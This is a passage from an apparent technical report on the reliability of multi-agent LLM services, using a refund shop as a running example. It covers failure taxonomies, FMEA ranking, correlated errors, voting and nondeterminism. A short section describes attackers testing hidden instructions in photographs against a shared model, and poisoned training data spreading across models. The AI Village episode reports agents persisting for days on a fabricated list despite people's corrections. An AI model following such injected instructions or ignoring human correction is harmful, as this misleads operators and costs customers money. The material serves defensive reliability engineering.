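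Runaway loops occur in the operational loop, in which an agent plans, acts and observes the result until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Suppose the verifier rejects a decision because the file contains no receipt, and the policy agent has no way to get one. The policy agent may reword the decision and resubmit it, and the verifier will reject it again. As the exchange grows, earlier attempts may drop out of the model's context, so the model may never detect the repetition. A counter in the harness that limits retries would stop the loop regardless. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that includes runaway loops and unbounded retries.

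Conduct failures can occur even when the loop runs and stops as designed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has permission, and the second agent complies. The records agent cannot send money, but an agent that can may do so if the records agent sends it the message "Identity confirmed, release €60". Developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account.

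At the network level, the simplest failure is a constraint that gets lost in a handoff. A customer writes that her coat has a torn sleeve and that the store has already given her €30 for it. The controller's summary reads "Refund request, torn coat, €60 paid". The policy agent awards €60 when it should award €30, and nothing in the summary indicates a detail is missing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an office chatbot asks a booking agent for flights without naming the departure airport or the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had used a structured form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask. But a form captures only the details its designer thought of, so a refund form with no field for earlier compensation would also lose the €30.

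False consensus can arise when several agents discuss or vote on a question. If they run on the same model, they may make the same mistake independently, which undermines the reason for having several. They may also persuade each other of a wrong answer. Training tends to make models agreeable, so an agent often moves towards the apparent majority, and each agent that moves makes the majority look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a correct minority view was abandoned after peers criticised it. In another case, later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantive evidence.

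A coordinator, such as the controller in the refund service, is a single point of failure. If it stops, no request moves, even if all the other agents are working, as in the Magentic-One runs where a content filter halted the orchestrator. A coordinator can do more damage while it is running. If it attaches the wrong order number to a request, every other agent will work on the wrong order, even if it does its own task correctly. According to Pan and colleagues, a chain of agents loses evidence through repeated summaries, and a dense network of peers can reinforce a false consensus.

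### Which failures turned up in practice

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used classification of these failures. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. They developed it from 150 traces, each a full record of one run, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

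Expert annotators agreed closely on how to apply the taxonomy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on half of the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agreed on 94%. This kappa measures agreement between the human annotators, but most of the labels came from the model. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that the model was 94% accurate when compared with human experts. He also lists the share of each failure mode, and the category totals below are sums of those shares.

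| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | About 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | About 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

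An earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, had shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and some later papers still quote them.

The first and third most common failure modes, repeating steps and not recognising when to stop, both involve loops that don't end properly, which supports putting a counter in the harness. Withholding information accounts for less than 1%. Lost details could be more common than that figure suggests, because some of their effects may appear under other modes, such as drifting from the task.

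These shares would be unreliable as probabilities for the refund service. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all several generations behind those in use in late 2026, and newer models may well repeat themselves less. The tasks were coding, mathematics and general agent benchmarks, with no real customers or money. The shares also don't account for how much harm each failure did. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the study doesn't map failures to system components, so an FMEA team has to do that itself.

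The results may also not apply to agents that belong to different organisations. MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of MAST's failure modes, including step repetition, the most common one, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Agents from different organisations can also fail in ways that MAST doesn't include, for instance when one agent never discovers that another could do the work.

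### What makes errors cascade

A cascade begins with an ordinary mistake by one agent. Reid and colleagues, whose framework covers agents deployed within and across organisations, identify three conditions that let it spread. Agents hand work to each other in free text, which leaves many ways for a wrong output to look acceptable. They share a model or a prompt, so the receiving agent is likely to miss the same mistakes as the sender. No agent compares the final result with the user's original request, so the result can be wrong even if each agent completes its own piece correctly.

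The refund service meets all three conditions. A misread delivery date can pass from agent to agent unchallenged, as the wrong list price did. If an agent stores the note "customer eligible for returns in late April", the error can also affect the customer's next request, even after somebody repairs the tool server.

Later agents seem to correct few of the mistakes made by earlier ones. In an experiment by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reducing the first agent's mistakes therefore improves reliability more than one might expect from a diagram of the system.

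Agents can spread an error through shared files without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude Sonnet agent that was asked to look up the list created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group already included models from different companies, so mixing models is at best a partial defence.

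Cascades are harder to notice and undo when they cross organisational boundaries. Even a shop that owns all its agents loses control of part of the system once a customer uses her own AI agent to request a refund. The customer's agent might use "returned" to mean "handed to the courier", while the shop's agent uses it to mean "received at the warehouse". A fixed message format doesn't help, because both meanings fit the field. The shop cannot inspect the other agent's logs, and it cannot take back a payment without the customer's cooperation or a formal dispute.

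Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping their systems simple. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other by design. When they did, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the original request in full. The refund service could easily do the same by sending the customer's own message with every summary.

### Four rows for the refund service

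The rows below take one failure mode from each level.

| Component and level | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection signal | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund-rule index (component) | Returns the old 14-day rule | Staff added the new rule without removing the old one | The service refuses customers who are entitled to a refund | The rule version in the case file differs from the current one | Withdraw the old rule when publishing the new one, and reject decisions that cite an expired version |
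| Payment call (operational loop) | Pays twice | The first payment succeeds, the reply times out, and the agent writes a new request with a new key | The customer receives €60 twice | The card processor's records show two payments for one case | The harness derives one key from the case number and reuses it, and checks the payment's status before any retry |
| Records agent (conduct) | Opens other customers' files | It may read every order, and searches by surname when an order number is incomplete | A privacy breach, even if the refund is right | The customer on the opened file is not the customer making the request | The tool server returns only the identified customer's orders |
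| Handoff from controller to policy agent (network) | Loses the €30 already paid | The controller summarises the request in free text | The shop overpays by €30 | An audit compares decisions with the original messages | Pass on the original message, and have the verifier read it |

The controls for the payment call and the records agent are outside the model, so they work whatever the model writes. The control for the handoff is weaker because it relies on a model to detect the €30.

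### Why the usual ranking can mislead

FMEA teams traditionally rank failure modes by a risk priority number. As *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* explains, the team scores each mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiplies the scores:

RPN = S × O × D

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. A team at the shop might arrive at these scores:

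| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses the €30 already paid | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |
| Applies the old refund rule | 5 | 4 | 7 | 140 |
| Opens other customers' files | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Pays twice | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |

Some teams examine only the modes whose product is above a cut-off. For example, *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* uses a cut-off of 100 to keep the number of modes manageable. At the shop, that cut-off would exclude the privacy breach, which is by far the most severe of the four modes. If one team member had persuaded the others to score its occurrence as 3, its product would have been 135 and the team would have kept it.

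Multiplying the scores is also unsound because they only give an order. An occurrence score of 2 might stand for one request in 100,000 and a score of 4 for one in 1,000, so the score doubles while the real frequency rises a hundredfold. Multiplication also treats the three scores as interchangeable, so a privacy breach scored 9 × 2 × 5 ranks the same as a minor nuisance scored 3 × 6 × 5. For payments, the detection score can be misleading as well. The duplicate payment gets a low detection score because the nightly comparison with the card processor will find it, but by then the customer has the money.

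A safer rule is to keep every mode with a top severity score, whatever its product. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, which concerns drugs in clinical trials, does this on a scale of 1 to 5 and then adds further modes by their criticality scores. The shop can rank the rest by estimated counts, set against the allowances in its specification:

- Old refund rule: if 5% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, the service wrongly refuses 50 customers a day and uses up the monthly allowance of 300 wrong outcomes in six days.
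- Lost €30: if 1% of the 30,000 monthly requests mention earlier compensation and the summary omits it in a tenth of them, the result is 30 wrong payments, the whole monthly allowance.
- Duplicate payment: if 0.2% of 18,000 payments time out and half of those had already gone through, the result is 18 duplicates, or 60% of the same allowance.

The percentages are guesses until the shop measures them, but it can check a guess about timeouts against the logs, which it can't do with a score of 5. The privacy breach comes first because of its severity, followed by the old rule, the lost €30 and the duplicate payment. The lost €30 and the duplicates would together cause 48 wrong payments, and the specification allows only 30, so the shop has to fix at least one of them. Reusing a payment key is a small change to the harness, so there is little reason to leave it until last.

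## Calculating the reliability of the whole from its parts

The ranked failure modes give the shop an estimated failure rate for each part of the refund service. The specification limits failures of the whole service, so the shop has to combine those rates. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, and errors usually come from assuming that the parts fail independently, meaning that the failure of one part doesn't change how likely another is to fail.

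### Steps in series

Parts are in series when the service works only if every one of them works. A refund passes through five such steps: the controller, the records agent, the policy agent, the verifier and the payment call. Suppose that each step handles 98% of requests correctly. If the steps fail independently, the share of requests that all five handle correctly is

0.98⁵ = 0.904

The service therefore fails on 9.6% of requests, or about 2,880 of the 30,000 it receives in a month, although no step fails on more than 2%. (The verifier can also catch other agents' mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.)

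Without the assumption of independence, the individual rates give only a range. In every 1,000 requests, each step fails on 20. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, 100 requests fail and the service succeeds on 90%. It can't do worse than that, because the number of failed requests can't exceed the total number of step failures. If all five steps fail on the same 20 requests, the service succeeds on 98%. It can't do better, because every request that defeats a step also defeats the service. For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the range is

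max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all steps work) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that both ends of this range can occur, so narrowing it requires further information. For unreliable steps, the range is too wide to be useful. For example, with four steps that are each 75% reliable, the lower bound is zero.

If every step failure ended in a wrong outcome, the refund service would miss its 1% limit even at the top of the range. To guarantee the limit, the shop could raise each step's reliability to 99.8%. The chance that at least one of the five steps fails would then be at most 5 × 0.2% = 1%, however the failures overlap. Assuming independent failures would lower the required reliability only slightly, to 99.799%.

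Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact reliability of the whole, without assuming that the steps fail independently, if testers measure each step only on requests that all the earlier steps handled correctly. A separate test set with clean order records may not meet this condition. The requests that the records agent gets wrong may also be hard for the policy agent, and a separate test set may contain too many or too few of them.

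### Availability

Availability follows the same rule if the service needs all of its dependencies at once. Suppose the shop has these four:

| Dependency | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model endpoint | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Identity service | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Order database | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| Payment server | 99.9% | 43 minutes |

If their outages are independent, all four are up together for

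0.995 × 0.999 × 0.990 × 0.999 = 0.983

of the time, or 98.3%. The other 1.7% of a 30-day month is about 12 hours. If all the outages coincided, the total would be only 7.2 hours.

The shop's specification requires 99.9% availability but counts time in a degraded mode as available. The model endpoint, order database and payment server each have such a mode, so their outages count toward a separate limit on degraded time of 7.2 hours a month. Together they could be down for 11.5 hours, which exceeds that limit. The identity service has no degraded mode, and its 43 minutes of downtime use up all the downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

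Improving the order database to 99.9% would cut the combined downtime from about 12 hours to under 6, while an identity service that never failed would cut it by only 43 minutes. Falling back to a second model provider would shorten the endpoint's outages, as long as the two providers don't depend on the same cloud.

### Redundancy and common causes

Parts are redundant when the service can still work after one of them fails. Suppose three policy agents each decide whether to grant a refund, and the shop follows the majority. Each agent is wrong on 10% of requests, and the vote is wrong if at least two of them are. If they fail independently:

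- exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of requests
- all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% of requests

The vote is therefore wrong on 2.8% of requests, less than a third of the rate for a single agent.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason. The three policy agents read the same case file and follow the same refund rules, so a wrong price or an ambiguous rule can mislead all of them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include such causes by using a standard method called the beta-factor model. It divides each agent's failures into a shared part, which defeats all the agents together, and an independent remainder. If half of each agent's failures share one cause, the calculation is:

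- The shared cause defeats all three agents on c = 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% of requests.
- On the other 95%, each agent fails at a rate of q = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 5.26%.
- At least two agents then fail on 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.80% of those requests.
- The vote is wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 5.8% of all requests.

The error rate is about twice what it would be if the agents failed independently, and most of it comes from the shared cause. Adding agents hardly lowers it. A vote among five independent agents would be wrong on 0.9% of requests, but with the same shared cause the rate is 5.1%, and no number of agents can bring it below 5%.

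According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N agents whose votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. For example, when ρ is 0.47, three agents count as about 1.5 independent ones.

The voter, meaning the program that combines the answers, can also fail. If it fails on a share v of requests, and the agents lose the vote on a share Φ, the total failure rate is

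v + (1 − v)Φ

The total is at least v, however good the agents are. The table shows the result for three agents that are each wrong on 10% of requests.

| Share of each agent's failures with a common cause | Perfect voter | Voter fails on 1% | Voter fails on 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| A quarter | 4.1% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Half | 5.8% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 10.9% | 14.5% |

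If half of the failures are shared and the voter fails on 5% of requests, the shop would do better with one agent and no vote.

Agents that share nothing except the request can still fail together. Suppose one request in eight includes a blurred photograph, and each of three agents independently gets 80% of those requests wrong and no others. Each agent is wrong on 10% of all requests, but the majority is wrong on 89.6% of those with blurred photographs. The vote is therefore wrong on 11.2% of all requests, more than a single agent. Any two of the agents are wrong together on 8% of requests, eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a model that included only accuracy and shared difficulty of this kind predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

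A vote on an amount is safer than a yes-or-no vote, because agents that give different wrong amounts don't form a majority, and the case can go to a reviewer. But agents often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

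### Why failing together helps a series and hurts redundancy

If two parts each fail on 10 of 100 requests and their failures are independent, the system would fail on 19 requests with the parts in series, and on one if the parts are redundant and either is enough. If the failures fully overlap, the system fails on 10 requests in both arrangements.

Bhardwaj and colleagues express this through the covariance, which here is the difference between how often two parts work together and how often they would if they were independent. For parts with success rates p₁ and p₂:

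P(both work) = p₁p₂ + covariance

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + covariance

Positive dependence between two parts raises the probability that both work and the probability that both fail by the same amount. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence and simply multiplies probabilities will therefore underestimate the reliability of a series, which needs both parts to work, and overestimate the reliability of a redundant pair, which fails only if both parts fail.

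### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Redundancy has a good record in hardware, where parts that wear out can fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it doesn't immediately follow that design faults in software also cause independent failures. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output, relies on this independence.

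In the best-known test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. It failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

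The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were geometry errors. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. One explanation they offered was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

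Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

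Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 generated programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still cut the average number of failures over the million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

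Results on other programming tasks have been less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and no combination of models beat the best single one.

### Two agents on one model

The agents in those experiments wrote programs in advance, whereas the agents in the refund service decide each case as it arrives. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested agents of the second kind and registered their hypotheses before collecting the results. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

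The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Gemma 3 12B from a different vendor. Each combination ran 6,000 tasks, which the paper calls missions. In the table, the overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed divided by the number on which at least one failed. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded, so a ratio of 1 would mean no association between their failures.

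| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Overlap | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 36.3% of missions and both succeeded on 59.7%. If their failures were independent, these rates would be 14.6% and 38.1%. Each observed rate is about 21.6 percentage points higher, which is the covariance. The pair was therefore much more reliable as a series system, where both agents must succeed, than multiplying their individual reliabilities suggests. It would be much less reliable than predicted as a redundant pair, where one success is enough.

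Part of this overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the association also appeared in two secondary experiments where the agents worked without seeing each other's output.

Changing the model significantly reduced the association in all three experiments. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. In the main experiment, the overlap was misleadingly higher with the different vendor because Ministral 8B often failed alone, which lowered the overlap in the same-vendor row. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in failure rates, and its fall from 131 to 107 was not statistically significant. In one of the secondary experiments, the odds ratio fell significantly but the overlap did not.

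The study used only one substitute from each vendor, too few to show whether vendors matter in general, and other evidence is mixed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found errors slightly more correlated within a provider's model family than across families (0.53 against 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks), but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference.

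The study has several other limitations. The substitute models differed in ability as well as identity. The researchers chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data, though they report all their measures. One researcher is affiliated with the company that develops the software under evaluation. The models were mid-sized and failed far more often than a payment service could accept, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for the refund shop.

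The shop's policy agent and verifier share a model, so the direction of the effect still matters. Suppose the policy agent is wrong on 2% of requests, and the verifier misses 10% of wrong decisions in a test with planted errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2%, or 60 wrong outcomes a month, well within the limit of 300. But in the same-model experiment, the second agent failed on 92% of the missions where the first had failed. If the verifier missed that share of the policy agent's real mistakes, 552 a month would get through.

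### A bound from measured joint runs

The simplest way to avoid assuming independence is to run the whole service on the same requests and count how often it succeeds. If that isn't possible, records of which parts succeed together can still narrow the range.

Suppose each of the five refund steps fails on 2% of requests and, for every step after the first, the previous step also failed in half of those cases. The first step adds 2% to the share of failed requests, and each later step adds at most 1%. The service therefore fails on at most 2% + 4 × 1% = 6% of requests, which raises the lower bound on its reliability from 90% to 94%.

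Bhardwaj and colleagues do this systematically by listing every combination of parts working and failing, which makes 16 combinations for four parts. A computer then searches all the ways of assigning probabilities to those combinations that fit the measured success rates of single parts, pairs and possibly triples, within sampling error. The bound is the lowest probability it finds for all parts working. The method assumes that the test missions are independent of one another, but it allows the parts to be dependent.

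The method was tested on four agents running on one model. All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of 717 missions. Using results for single agents and pairs, the method gave a lower bound of 24.6% on this success rate, with 95% confidence. Adding results for triples raised the bound to 41.2%. The bound holds only for the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement tested. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so the calculation suits small systems.

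A common shortcut is to fit a standard statistical model of dependence to the pairs and report its confidence bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case where the pairs matched the fitted model but the triples did not. The nominal 95% bound was valid in 36% of runs with 250 missions but only 1% of runs with 2,000, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Chen found a similar discrepancy in real results from 67 models. All 67 answered 5.2% of the mathematics problems incorrectly, whereas a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%, since a vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave. The 5.2% figure is fairly uncertain because it rests on only 17 of 330 problems.

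### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues examined whether a vote among different models beats the best of them. Their agent reads images of a European Chemicals Agency web page and extracts a substance's hazard codes. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of codes matches the agency's record. They ran three models ten times each on nine substances and compared each model alone with a majority vote, which kept every code that at least two models reported.

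No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. The table shows the results for the seven substances with several codes, and the estimated failure rate if such substances make up 80% of requests. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions in the statistical analysis and do not include sampling error.

| Configuration | Wrong answers, substances with several codes | Estimated overall failure rate |
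| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, which made none. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent, not the average one. The calculated range assumes independent agents and a voter that fails on 0.1% of requests. If the voter failed on 5%, the lower end of the range would rise to 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

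The one wrong vote began with a lost call to Gemini. That left two answers, so both had to contain a code for the vote to keep it, and one of them omitted a code. The calculation had not included this fallback rule. (Lost messages affect different arrangements of agents differently, which tests with injected faults can measure.)

The sample is too small to say much about common causes. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they would both fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. All of Gemini's errors were on one substance and Qwen's were on three others, which could easily happen by chance with only seven substances. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped.

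### A shared model is a shared target

These failure rates are for ordinary requests and do not cover an attacker, who looks for an input that makes every agent fail at once. If the provider also rents the shop's model to the public, a dishonest customer can test hidden instructions in photographs on it until one works. Wording that works on the policy agent may well work on the verifier too.

Using different models makes it harder for one attack to compromise several of them, but doesn't rule it out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats vendor names as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. Poisoned training data can therefore reach several models, and an attack developed against one may work on another. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more correlated as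 the models become more capable, so a group of the best available models may be the least diverse.

The shop can run a different kind of check by comparing the refund with the card receipt. Ordinary code can do this, so instructions hidden in a photograph don't affect it. To get an overpayment past this check, an attacker would also need to alter the receipt data or break into the code.

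## Measuring reliability in the laboratory

The calculations in the previous section use failure rates that the refund shop has only guessed. To measure them, the shop has to run the service on test requests with known answers. One pass through a test set gives an average accuracy, which Pan and colleagues regard as a measure of capability only. To make a claim about reliability, the shop also has to check whether the service gets the same request right every time, and do enough runs to rule out a failure rate higher than the one it claims.

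### Every attempt, or at least one

Suppose two refund services both average 90%. Service A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Service B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A single run of each task can't tell them apart, but eight runs can:

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on all eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
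| Succeeds on at least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |

The measure in the second row comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer-service simulation mentioned earlier. They define pass^k as the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code generation, where a programmer can run tests on several attempts and keep the one that works. If p is the probability of success on a given task, then

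pass^k = average of pᵏ over tasks

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over tasks

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k for that task as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). If a task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

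Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks at one attempt but had a pass^8 below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore between services A and B: it solved some tasks nearly every time, and its results on others were largely luck.

Newer models still show this gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 31%. On another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero because the model never succeeded, so a small gap is a good sign only if the success rate is high.

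Customers of the refund service normally ask once, so services A and B would get the same share of requests wrong, but the shop would still prefer B because its failures are predictable. The difference also matters for security. If a service wrongly approves invalid claims at random 10% of the time, a customer who submits the same invalid claim eight times has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one approval. For wrong approvals, the shop should therefore measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

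### Why identical runs differ

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. In practice, the same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the answers should be identical because the model always takes the most probable token.

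Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The calculations that a language model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order, and the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result each time. The problem therefore does not usually come from a chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation.

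A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To run fast, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A change in other customers' traffic can therefore slightly alter the probabilities for the refund shop's request. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from the new token.

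Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the low-level arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed the server, raising the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42 in a separate speed test.

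The shop rents its model, so only the provider could make this change. It would help engineers debug by letting them replay a failure exactly. It wouldn't make the answers correct, though, and a customer who worded the same request slightly differently could still get a different decision.

Small differences matter more for agents, because each action determines what the agent finds next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to change Django, a web framework. The model generated the same 93 tokens both times. In one run, the agent then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

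In the same study, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the gap. A reported improvement of two or three points from one run may therefore be due to chance. With the typical variation they found, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 full passes through the test set for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

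Testers can learn more from the same runs by comparing two versions task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run of it succeeds, and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status differs between the versions. Suppose the shop changes a prompt and retests 300 tasks. Twenty tasks that the service used to solve consistently now fail in at least one run, and eight have changed the other way. The share of consistently solved tasks has fallen by only four points, but if the new prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The shop should therefore look at those 20 tasks before releasing the change.

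### Twelve measures of agent reliability

The most detailed laboratory study of agent reliability so far is the one by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was the validation set of GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

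| Group | Metrics | How they measured them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Compared the five runs of each task |
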